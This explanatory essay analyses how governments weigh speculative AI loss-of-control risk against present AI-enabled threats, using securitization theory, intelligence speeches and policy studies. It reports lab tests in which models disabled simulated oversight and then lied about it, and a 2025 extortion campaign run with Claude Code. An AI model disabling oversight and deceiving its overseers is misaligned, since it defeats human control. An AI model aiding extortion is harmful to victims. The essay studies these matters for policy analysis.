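# How security policy debates weigh speculative long-term AI risks against present threats

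## Two time frames of AI danger and the concepts used to study them

Governments, intelligence agencies and armed forces treat artificial intelligence as a security matter for two reasons. Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI systems to break into computers and defraud people, and officials want to stop them. Officials also warn of events that have never happened, such as highly capable AI systems escaping all human control. Both concerns often appear in the same speech or strategy, although they rest on different kinds of evidence. Scholars of security policy study how officials weigh these concerns against each other, and which laws, institutions and military choices result.

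An extortion campaign from the summer of 2025 is a clear example of the near-term danger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how a criminal misused Claude Code, the American AI company's programming agent. The criminal had it scan thousands of the gateways staff use to log in to their employers' networks, harvest passwords, and disguise malicious programs as Microsoft tools. Claude Code then sorted the stolen files, estimated how large a ransom to ask based on each victim's finances, and drafted the ransom notes. The campaign may have reached at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Most demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than locking them as such attackers usually do.

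The other danger, losing control of AI, has not yet harmed anyone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, describes scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require three things. The systems would need the skills to defeat oversight, such as concealing what they do, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to new machines. They would also need a tendency to use those skills against the people in charge. Finally, someone would have to deploy them where they could do damage, for instance with access to an energy grid. Some experts think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others find that implausible because they expect that AI will never acquire the skills or that monitoring will catch dangerous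 behavior in time. From evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time could not cause a loss of control, though the relevant skills were improving.

### What "speculative" means

A *present threat* is a harm from AI that has already occurred and can recur, such as the extortion campaign. A *speculative long-term risk* is a harm that has not yet occurred in full, so people must estimate its likelihood from arguments and forecasts.

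Some behaviors that could form part of a full loss of control have already appeared in laboratory tests. In tests that Bengio and colleagues review, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The setting was artificial, and nobody lost control of anything. Much of the dispute among experts is about whether such behaviors foreshadow a full loss of control.

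*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems that actively undermine controls and people who passively cede control to them, while Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on the subject to the active kind. An estimate of "the risk of loss of control" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author used. *Superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, figures in the most far-reaching scenarios, but neither definition requires it. The label "long-term" is also imprecise, since the Singapore document already treats highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as "an imminent concern."

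Calling a risk speculative describes the quality of the evidence and leaves its probability open. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that matter for loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate. They assessed whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They grade good evidence for a property "highly plausible," weaker evidence "weakly plausible," and very poor or evenly conflicting evidence "speculative," regardless of which conclusion it favors.

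They graded self-replication as speculative because one study suggested that AI systems had the ability and another suggested that they did not. They graded loss of control as a whole one level higher, as weakly plausible. "Speculative" therefore has a narrower meaning in their scheme than in the definition above, and none of the grades is a probability.

If people look hard for a danger in the place where it would show and find nothing, they should lower their estimate of its likelihood. But weak evidence is less reassuring for the most dangerous properties because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test. For example, nobody should release an AI system onto the internet to see whether it can be caught again. The systems in their studies also date from mid-2025 or earlier, a generation behind the best ones at the time of writing.

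The drawback of this defense is that if no feasible test could confirm a fear, none could remove it either, and a society that paid for protection against every imaginable risk would run out of money. Uuk and colleagues accept this and advise regulators to pay for better tests without taking resources away from risks with firmer evidence.

The two dangers also differ in how well their expected losses can be calculated. Since the economist Frank Knight's work of 1921, many scholars have used *risk* for cases with known odds and *uncertainty* for cases without them. An insurer with records of thousands of burglaries might calculate that a shop has a 2 percent chance each year of losing $50,000, which is an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and use that to set a premium. AI-assisted extortion is moving toward risk in this sense because it has victims, sums and dates, although Bengio and colleagues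 find that systematic data on AI-enabled crime are still limited.

Loss of control is a more speculative, long-term risk. Suppose one expert puts its yearly chance at one in a million and another at one in ten, and neither can show the other wrong. Even if they agree on the size of the harm, their expected losses differ by a factor of 100,000. Uuk and colleagues grade the evidence instead of estimating probabilities, largely because exact probabilities would be hard to justify. Policymakers still have to decide what to do, and Bengio and colleagues call their position an "evidence dilemma," in which early action may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave a society exposed.

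### How an issue becomes a security issue

Governments do not decide which dangers to treat as security matters on evidence alone. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the best-known account of how an issue becomes a security matter, a process they called *securitization*. Securitization starts from ordinary politics, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes as officials handling an issue within the normal legal and political rules while the public can contest what they do.

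A *securitizing actor*, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that an issue poses an *existential threat*, a danger to the survival of a *referent object*. The referent object is the thing in need of protection, which may be a state or humanity as a whole. The declaration is a "speech act." In a passage that E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde compare it to making a bet or naming a ship, in which saying the words performs the act. The *audience*, perhaps a parliament or the voters, then accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the declaration is only an attempt, which scholars call a securitizing move. Acceptance allows the actor to take *exceptional measures* that ordinary politics would not have allowed, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

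Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, give an American example. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability. The program would be modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission is the actor, Congress is the audience, and the program is the exceptional measure. The United States is the referent object, and the implied threat is that China will develop AGI first.

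President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think normal politics can handle such a rule, since drug makers and the aviation industry have similar duties. But they think a regime in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every AI system above some level of capability would probably need securitization first. They add that securitization can also happen without any speech, when agencies begin to handle an issue as a threat.

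A securitized danger can still be real. Calling an issue securitized means that someone presented it as a threat to survival and persuaded their audience. Astronomers who found an asteroid on course for Earth would also have to persuade governments of the threat, even though the asteroid was real. Nor does successful securitization show that a danger is large. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, yet few governments declare emergencies over them. The theory therefore does not help estimate how likely loss of control is, but it does help explain who gains which powers once the claim succeeds. Wæver himself warned that states may exploit securitization to expand their power without good reason.

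### Threats, risks and shared pictures of the future

The 1998 theory of securitization fits an identifiable enemy better than a danger for which no one is clearly responsible. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, a paper on climate change, Corry (2012) therefore separated two kinds of security politics. One deals with threats, which cause harm directly, and the other with risks, the conditions that make harm possible. The politics of risk leads to long-term precaution, and Corry denied that it was securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, adapting a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues (2024), treat both kinds as securitization and add ordinary politics as a separate category.

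Officials can discuss an AI model that finds software flaws in three ways. In *threat-based framing*, an official names a hostile state that will use the model to attack power stations, and asks for urgent action and freedom from the usual constraints. In *risk-based framing*, the official points to unpatched computers and poorly tested models as the conditions under which an attack could succeed, and asks for regulation, safety margins and resilience. An official who keeps to ordinary politics weighs the model's dangers against its benefits and looks for a compromise. Officials freely use risk-based framing for dangers whose odds nobody knows, so it does not presuppose risk in Knight's sense.

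If the risk-based kind counts as securitization, so does a good deal of routine regulation, and the term becomes less precise. But scholars who exclude it and look only for emergencies will miss security policy made through ordinary administrative procedures.

*Macrosecuritization* is securitization at a global level, often with humanity as the referent object. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in 2009 for threats broad enough to organize many smaller securitizations under them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Sears's (2023) argument that past attempts failed mainly because rival great powers put national power and security ahead of humanity's survival. States also attract loyalty more easily than humanity does, because they have rivals to define themselves against. But national policy can also serve global security. If a government requires AI developers to block help with biological weapons,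 it protects foreigners too, even if its only aim is to protect its own citizens.

Speeches about danger persuade more easily when listeners already share a picture of what is coming, which scholars call an *imaginary*. *Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) distinguishes imaginaries, which are collective and guide what institutions fund, build and forbid, from imagination, which belongs mainly to individuals. In one influential definition, Sheila Jasanoff describes an imaginary as a vision of a desirable future that a group shares, institutions have stabilized, and people act out in public. Other scholars study apocalyptic imaginaries, which are shared visions of feared futures.

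Mary Kaldor's account of the Cold War in Europe shows how an imagined conflict can organize real activity. Her "imaginary war" consisted of military exercises, war games and espionage as well as talk. A shared picture of escaped superintelligence could similarly organize budgets and test programs, whether or not a system ever escapes. The concept of an imaginary remains loose, and Biegon and colleagues concede that scholars have adopted the term faster than they have clarified its meaning or the methods for studying it.

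### From the American commission to the language of security

American officials treated AI as a security matter well before chatbots made it a popular topic. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission reported between 2019 and 2021. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class its work as threat-based, with China as the named adversary and AI as a strategic asset in the contest.

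The referent object widened in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and listed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it concerns extinction and invokes dangers that have justified exceptional measures before. That reading is open to doubt, since the statement names no adversary, proposes no particular measure and calls the danger a risk. It could almost as easily be grouped with the statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class as risk-based. Participants in those meetings warned of catastrophe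 and asked for research and international governance.

Six months later, in November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which both the United States and China attended. According to Bengio and colleagues, the resulting Bletchley Declaration identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI and listed misuse, control problems and cybersecurity together, so one diplomatic text covered both time frames. It also recognized effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the second left them out to concentrate on frontier risks.

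From 2025 the vocabulary shifted from safety toward security. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that February, and in June the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name. Official texts still included the distant scenario, however. Uuk and colleagues note that the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI listed loss of control as one of four systemic risks for assessment and mitigation.

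## How official texts join future scenarios to current attacks

The European code lists loss of control alongside three other risks without explaining how they relate to each other. Officials can also connect current attacks to future catastrophes more closely. They can present today's attack as the first stage of the catastrophe, treat AI as a multiplier of old threats, or use one word, such as "control," for both current and future problems. Each of these links is a different claim and needs different evidence.

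### Four ways to link the time frames

Officials commit themselves to the least when they list future and current dangers side by side. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 does this in a sentence quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing: "Substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control." The sentence mentions misuse, a present threat, and loss of control, a speculative risk, without relating them. The signatories did name one common cause, which is that nobody fully understands what the most capable systems can do. A government that found loss of control far-fetched could still sign, because it could read the sentence as mainly about misuse. But such a list does not help a finance minister decide how much to spend on each danger.

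An official who presents a current event as the first stage of a catastrophe makes a strong claim, though the event might be an early sign of what is coming. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), staff of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, discuss a "warning shot" that might come before a full loss of control. They doubt that control would vanish overnight, and borrow Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "gradually, and then suddenly." The House of Lords Library cites evidence of such early signs. In January 2025 the first *International AI Safety Report* found "rudimentary versions" of some abilities that could undermine oversight, and in December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found that some of the abilities needed to evade human control were improving.

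The extortion campaign of 2025 would be a poor early sign of AI systems escaping human control. Anthropic's safeguards failed, but Claude Code still did what the criminal using it wanted. The campaign showed that an AI system can do much of the work of an intrusion, a skill that an uncontrolled system would also need. It gave no evidence that AI systems tend to turn against the people directing them.

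A current harm can also cause a later one. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue that widespread disinformation can weaken democratic accountability and oversight, making it easier for a few people or companies to concentrate power. Researchers can check each step of this argument separately. If disinformation spreads but oversight stays as strong as before, the argument fails at its first step, however AI develops later.

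Officials who treat AI as a multiplier say it makes familiar threats faster, cheaper or larger. Ken Klippenstein, an American journalist, quotes two examples in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026). In a threat assessment it finished in September 2024, the Department of Homeland Security described AI as "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face," including deepfakes, financial crime and the spread of knowledge about chemical and biological weapons. RAND, a research organization that studied global catastrophes for the same department, wrote of AI "adding entropy and chaos to already-wicked problems."

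The idea that AI multiplies existing threats suits existing agencies, which can keep their current list of enemies and consider how AI might help each one. Klippenstein takes it as a reason to dismiss talk of an AI apocalypse, but RAND wrote only that chaos "does not require" superintelligent AI. If AI sped up a nuclear crisis, the result could be catastrophic without any new kind of danger. The idea fails for dangers with no earlier version, such as AI systems that nobody can switch off, because there are no past losses to multiply.

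An official text can link current and future risks by using the same word for both, without stating how they connect. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote in its Annual Threat Assessment that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. "Control" could refer to rules about who may use AI and for what, an officer's ability to call off a drone, or engineers' ability to shut down a system that resists them. Senators who worry about different kinds of control can all agree with the sentence. But they may disagree when they write a budget, because the remedies are, respectively, a law, a reliable off switch and a research program.

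### The American statement to the Senate

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, presented that assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18, 2026. According to the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she brought up AI in two places.

She first raised AI under cyber threats. After naming China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups as the main attackers, she said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate these threats." Her example was an August 2025 operation in which "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort government bodies, health care and emergency services, and religious institutions. She did not name the tool, but the details match the Claude Code campaign.

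Gabbard then discussed the Arctic before turning to AI as a subject in its own right. She called China the most capable competitor in the field. She said that people must keep control over the uses of AI and over machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people." She added that militaries had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions.

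She never connected the extortion to the machines. It was an example of human attackers working faster, and she gave no example of a machine acting on its own. Her statement puts the two dangers side by side, using a multiplier in one passage and the shared word "control" in the other.

Some press coverage tied current attacks to the future more closely than the official texts did. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reported that Gabbard, the head of American intelligence, said a "China-run" extortion operation "foretold the future." In her opening statement, she did not attribute the operation to any country, and she presented it as an example of what was already happening. Anthropic had described the attacker as a criminal.

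The sentence about machines could refer to weapons or to an AI system that has escaped its operators. The remarks on targeting follow soon after it, and Gabbard ended the sentence with "across all domains," a phrase military planners use for land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. She may therefore have meant armed drones, perhaps an enemy's, that choose targets without a human decision. But nothing in the statement rules out an escaped AI system.

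Neither reading makes the sentence a forecast. Intelligence officers have a vocabulary for likelihood, and Gabbard used it elsewhere, as when she said that North Korea "probably" stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. She also introduced dozens of judgments with "the IC [intelligence community] assesses." The sentence about machines has no such introduction, and its only hedge is "may threaten to." In it, Gabbard states what people must make sure of but doesn't estimate how likely the danger is, so it can't be accurately cited as an intelligence finding that AI systems will probably slip out of control.

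*DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from Gabbard's office, ODNI, reproduces her prepared text, which contains the same words, so they were not a slip of the tongue. The two versions differ elsewhere. In the prepared text, the wide adoption of AI "poses risks" even if China overtakes the United States. When she spoke, Gabbard dropped the clause about China and called the risks "serious." This slightly separated the danger of the technology from the competition with China, although China still came first in her passage on AI.

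### The written assessment and its silences

The written assessment is milder than the speech about both the present and the future. Its cyber section covers the same states and ransomware groups but does not mention AI or the August 2025 operation. In a separate section on AI, about a page long, the agencies list cyber operations among the things that AI has "the potential" to influence. They also ask for "careful human engineering" to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone broadly deploys the military and intelligence applications they have just described, such as uncrewed vehicles and the analysis of huge datasets. The phrase about machines violating American interests appears only in the speech.

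Klippenstein reads the assessment as evidence against alarm. He quotes three passages from it and concludes, "No human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising." His description of the document is correct. Its 34 pages contain no scenario in which superintelligent AI appears, AI destroys humanity or an AI system escapes its operators.

His other claims are weaker. He writes that the agencies think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there." Yet two of the three passages he quotes are about human control of machines and the risk of AI autonomy, and neither is a bigger version of an old threat. He also calls the three passages the "sum total" of what the agencies have to say about the dangers of AI. That leaves out their warning that foreign progress in AI is challenging American security advantages, as well as Gabbard's statement, which she said conveyed the agencies'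 assessment and not her own views.

It is unclear how much the scenario's absence proves. The agencies write that they focus on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year," so a danger they expected in 2035 might not qualify. But they do not keep strictly to that limit. They project that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also include some threats because early attention "may help head off greater threats in the future," a reason that people who fear loss of control also give.

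The section on quantum computing is the closest comparison. In it, the agencies warn of a quantum computer powerful enough to break the encryption that protects bank transfers, medical records and government secrets. No country has built one, and the agencies call the timeframe unclear, but they are still willing to describe the harm it could do. They are also willing to use extreme language, warning that the war in Ukraine could grow into "an existential threat to the Homeland" through nuclear escalation.

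One possible explanation is that mathematicians can specify which codes a large quantum computer would break, but experts disagree on how, or whether, an AI system would escape control. Another is politics, since Gabbard told the senators that the assessment followed the order of priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. The agencies may also have thought the scenario unlikely, or kept their views for the classified briefings they offer policymakers in the document. The public text fits all of these explanations equally well.

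The treatment of disinformation is another reason not to infer much from what the assessments omit. At the hearing on the 2024 assessment, intelligence officials spoke at length about AI in election interference and propaganda. Defense One found no meaningful mention of the subject in the 2026 assessment or hearing, and noted that the Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled government efforts against misinformation. AI-made disinformation had continued, and European officials were still warning of it that same week. An assessment can omit a present threat that still exists, so the absence of a speculative one is weak evidence that the agencies thought it unreal.

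The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) faults the assessment for the opposite reason, arguing that it understates cyber risks, which are already here. Klippenstein's evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that in March 2026 the American agencies did not publicly rank an AI catastrophe among their leading near-term threats.

### The head of MI5 on autonomous AI

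Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, connected the two time frames more openly in a speech on October 16, 2025, which MI5 released as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. Most of the speech dealt with terrorism and hostile states. He said MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020. Over a year, the number of people under investigation for acting on behalf of foreign states had risen by 35 percent, and MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal Iran-backed plots.

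McCallum raised AI near the end of his speech, as "one last risk I can't ignore," and gave no figures. He began with current threats, saying that would-be terrorists try to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and scouting targets, and that states use it to manipulate elections and sharpen cyber-attacks. He then described how MI5 uses AI itself, for instance to find the one photograph showing a gun among the many its officers have collected. After that, he said that MI5, "while contending with today's threats," also had to look ahead to "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control."

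He immediately added a disclaimer, saying he would choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and scaremongering. "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios," he said, and he described himself as on the whole a "tech optimist." He concluded that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause it.

McCallum placed present and future threats side by side and made clear which were which. He used the word "also" to separate them, and he did not suggest that terrorists' use of chatbots would lead to systems that escape control. Nor did he link the two through a shared word, since he used "control" only for the future danger. Listeners could therefore tell more easily than Gabbard's audience could which claims rested on casework and which on anticipation.

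Because McCallum said he was not making a forecast, he had to show only that the possibility of AI evading control deserved some thought. He asked only that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute be "thinking deeply" about it. In securitization theory, this is hardly a securitizing move, because he requested no exceptional measure. The argument's weakness is that it would justify some thought about almost any conceivable danger, and it does not indicate how much. It is also hard to refute, because McCallum will not have been wrong even if no AI system ever evades control.

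Others repeated the speech with less of its caution. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the potential risk from "rogue" AI, a word McCallum had not used, though it did quote his remark about Hollywood. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, submitted a question for debate in the House of Lords on January 8, 2026. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given the "recent threat update warning" from the head of MI5. McCallum had said that MI5 needed to study a possibility, but Lord Fairfax presented this as a warning and a reason for the government to act. The House of Lords Library's briefing for the debate quoted the full passage, including the disclaimer.

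Another British intelligence chief later used stronger words for a more familiar danger. AP's *UK Cyberspying Chief Calls AI 'an Unstoppable Force' and Warns About Russia* (2026) reports a May 2026 lecture by Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. In AP's account, she warned that people were turning AI into a weapon in ways that fall just short of traditional warfare. That threat is already present, though her phrase "an unstoppable force" might suggest a more speculative one, a technology beyond anyone's control.

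### The vocabulary of 25 American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. This is a broader approach than a close reading of two speeches, which cannot show how officials usually talk. A code is a label that an analyst attaches to a passage, such as "adversary" for a sentence about a hostile state. The researchers drew their first codes from securitization theory, added more after a first round of analysis, and ended with thirty. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

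They found the sharpest contrast between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and President Biden's 2023 executive order. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of codings in the report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. The report had 696 references to China, and "risk" accounted for 42.24 percent of the codings in the order.

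Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language, so that a national security commission looks for adversaries while a White House writing policy for the whole government looks for risks to manage. They also consider whether the party in power explains the difference, because most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call the evidence inconclusive, and a 2020 Trump order on trustworthy AI in federal agencies mostly used risk-based language.

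These two texts cannot settle the matter because they differ in too many ways. The commission's report, which the study cites as the 2019 interim report, predates ChatGPT, while the order came a year after ChatGPT's release. The order also belongs to a different genre from the report. Executive orders tell agencies what to do, so it would contain a lot about regulation whatever its drafters feared. Subject matter plays a part as well. "Militarization" reached 43.7 percent in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which informs members of Congress and has no military role.

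The counts of codes that appeared together bear more directly on the link between time frames. This selection shows how often four of the codes shared a passage with words for danger:

| Code | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

"Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times, more often than with any other code in the study's published table, even though "security" was about twice as common in the corpus as "control." Writers who discussed catastrophe therefore tended to discuss control too. "Catastrophic" never appeared with "militarization," so writers did not discuss catastrophe in the same passages as military competition. "Control" appeared with "threat" only 14 times, so the texts mostly linked control to risks rather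 than threats.

That pattern is consistent with the idea that "control" connects present and future concerns, but does not prove it. The published totals do not separate control of an AI system from export controls, arms control or a government's control over companies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also did not code for time. Their threat-based and risk-based categories do not correspond to present and future, because someone can describe a future superintelligence as a threat, or last year's extortion as a risk to manage.

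The choice of texts limits the study further. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells selected government documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, which partly explains why "security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 uses. Only two outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*, represent the press. The article gives no figure for how often two coders working independently would have agreed. The Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which employs both researchers and focuses on the kind of danger they study, funded the work. These limits don't make the counts wrong, and the researchers did include texts that contradict one another. But the 25 chosen texts can only illustrate the ways American institutions speak about AI, not show how common each way is.

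### Statements by African governments

Iluobe and Selvan found a different balance in Africa. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued by ten governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with a set of national AI strategies. They divided the dangers into proximate ones, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime, and structural ones, such as the concentration of power, weaker human oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. They coded every document by hand because they considered the collection too small and varied for automated analysis.

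Nearly every government presented AI mainly as a means of economic development. Nigeria tied it to the goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wanted to become a hub for the continent. When officials discussed danger, they focused overwhelmingly on near-term dangers. Iluobe and Selvan classed the statements of Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda as championing development with little attention to risk. They found that Morocco had stressed the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country.

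Speeches and written policy did not always match. Ethiopia's national strategy scored medium to high for its attention to safety, while its leaders' public statements scored low. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda also scored lower in public statements than in their strategies. In Washington, the speech used more alarming language than the written policy. Researchers who sampled only speeches could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about what a government fears from those who sampled only strategies.

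Iluobe and Selvan think scarce resources only partly explain the African pattern. A government short of hospitals and electricity may leave uncertain dangers for later, but disinformation and lost jobs are already present, and dependence on foreign technology is growing now. They add that near-term harms are easier to govern because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations. Politicians also notice deepfakes partly because deepfakes depict them. Altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped to inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections, while there is no known comparable episode involving a loss of control over AI.

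Iluobe and Selvan's finding that structural dangers are "largely absent" depends partly on how they classified risks. Kenya's strategy discusses data colonialism, meaning the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies, and the power of large platforms. Both look like the concentration of power, which Iluobe and Selvan class as structural. They conclude that structural risks receive "no attention at all" in existing policy, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Their collection also omits some statements because of language barriers and includes only occasions on which AI was the main subject.

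The study also does not measure a difference between Africa and the West. Its speakers are mostly heads of government and ministers promoting investment, while Gabbard and McCallum run services responsible for reporting threats. American officials can sound much like the study's speakers on similar occasions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts, including a 2024 speech by Secretary of State Antony Blinken at an event on AI and sustainable development, and found no immediate threats or future risks in his speech.

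## How urgency is produced when the technology is uncertain

Officials who warn of future AI dangers often say that governments must act soon, even when they admit that nobody knows how the technology will develop. Uncertainty is usually a reason to wait and learn more, but waiting also has drawbacks, and a small calculation shows when they outweigh the value of what a government would learn.

### A model of acting and waiting

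Suppose a government suspects that AI is about to cause a new kind of harm. It can pay $10 billion now for a measure that gives full protection, or wait a year, after which it will know whether the threat is real. If the threat is not real, waiting saves the $10 billion. If it is real, the country suffers damage D during that year, and the government still has to pay the $10 billion.

Call the probability that the threat is real p. Acting now costs 10 whatever happens. Waiting costs D + 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is p(D + 10). Acting now is the cheaper choice when p(D + 10) is greater than 10, which is the same as

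D > 10(1 − p)/p

D has to exceed 10 at p = 0.5, 90 at p = 0.1, and 990 at p = 0.01.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10 percent or more. The model's p is narrower, because it is the chance that one year's delay lets the damage happen. An official who spreads a 10 percent chance evenly over 50 years gives the coming year only 0.2 percent, which raises the threshold that D must exceed to almost 5,000.

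Anyone who wants the government to hurry has to persuade it that p or D is higher than it thought. The usual arguments for urgency all do one or the other.

The model assumes that the government will know more after a year. If it learned nothing in that year, it would face the same choice with the same p and would have gained nothing by waiting. This could realistically happen with AI. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the abilities that matter for automating AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

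The model also leaves out any harm done by the measure itself. Suppose a rushed measure, such as an emergency law that is never repealed, does permanent harm worth 5 that a year's preparation would have avoided. Acting now then costs 15. With p = 0.1 and D = 100, waiting costs 11, so the government should wait, although it should act now if haste is harmless. At the same p, acting now is the better choice only if D exceeds 140.

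### A rival may get there first

The race argument raises D by adding an enemy's gain to the damage. Jim Mitre, who directs research on global and emerging risks at RAND but testified in his own name, made this argument to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in March 2025, in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans, available "at the touch of a button." A country with such a model might carry out what Mitre called a "splendid first cyber strike," finding and exploiting so many flaws in an enemy's networks that the enemy could not strike back in kind.

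If the first country to build a weapon can use it to disarm the others, a country that delays by a year could lose its defenses. Mitre conceded that the pace of AI is "uncertain and hotly debated" and gave no probability. He called AGI plausible and its consequences profound, and concluded that the national security community should plan for it.

Other parts of his testimony weaken the case for a race. Mitre cited the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. If that holds for AI, a country that finishes a year behind loses much less than the first-strike scenario implies. He also warned that states might act on what they believe about a rival's abilities, and that miscalculation could lead to arms buildups or preemptive attacks. A country that starts a crash program therefore gives its rival more reason to feel threatened.

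Mitre's recommendations were fairly modest. In a video accompanying the testimony, he asked the government to understand the technology, experiment with it, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. Understanding and planning are relatively inexpensive. The experiments are riskier, because he wanted the government to use them to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon," and a rival could easily interpret that search as the start of the race Mitre feared.

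Fear of a rival can also be a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, believes that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for wanting a pause in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If they are right, the leader's research also helps the follower, so moving faster doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead.

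### Damage that nobody can undo

A failure of AI policy does far less damage if the country can fix it. Suppose the failure causes losses of 5 a year. If the country can fix it after one year, D is 5, and at p = 0.1 the government should wait. If the failure is permanent and the government discounts future losses at 5 percent a year, D is 5/0.05, or 100, and the government should act.

One example is AI models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download such a model, retrain it for hostile purposes and keep the copy, so the developer cannot take it back. According to the literature review *AI in War and by the Military*, Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and Matheny (2024) concluded that governments need the capacity to evaluate models before release. This is a strong case for acting early, partly because a developer who postpones a release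 can still publish the next month if the evaluators find nothing.

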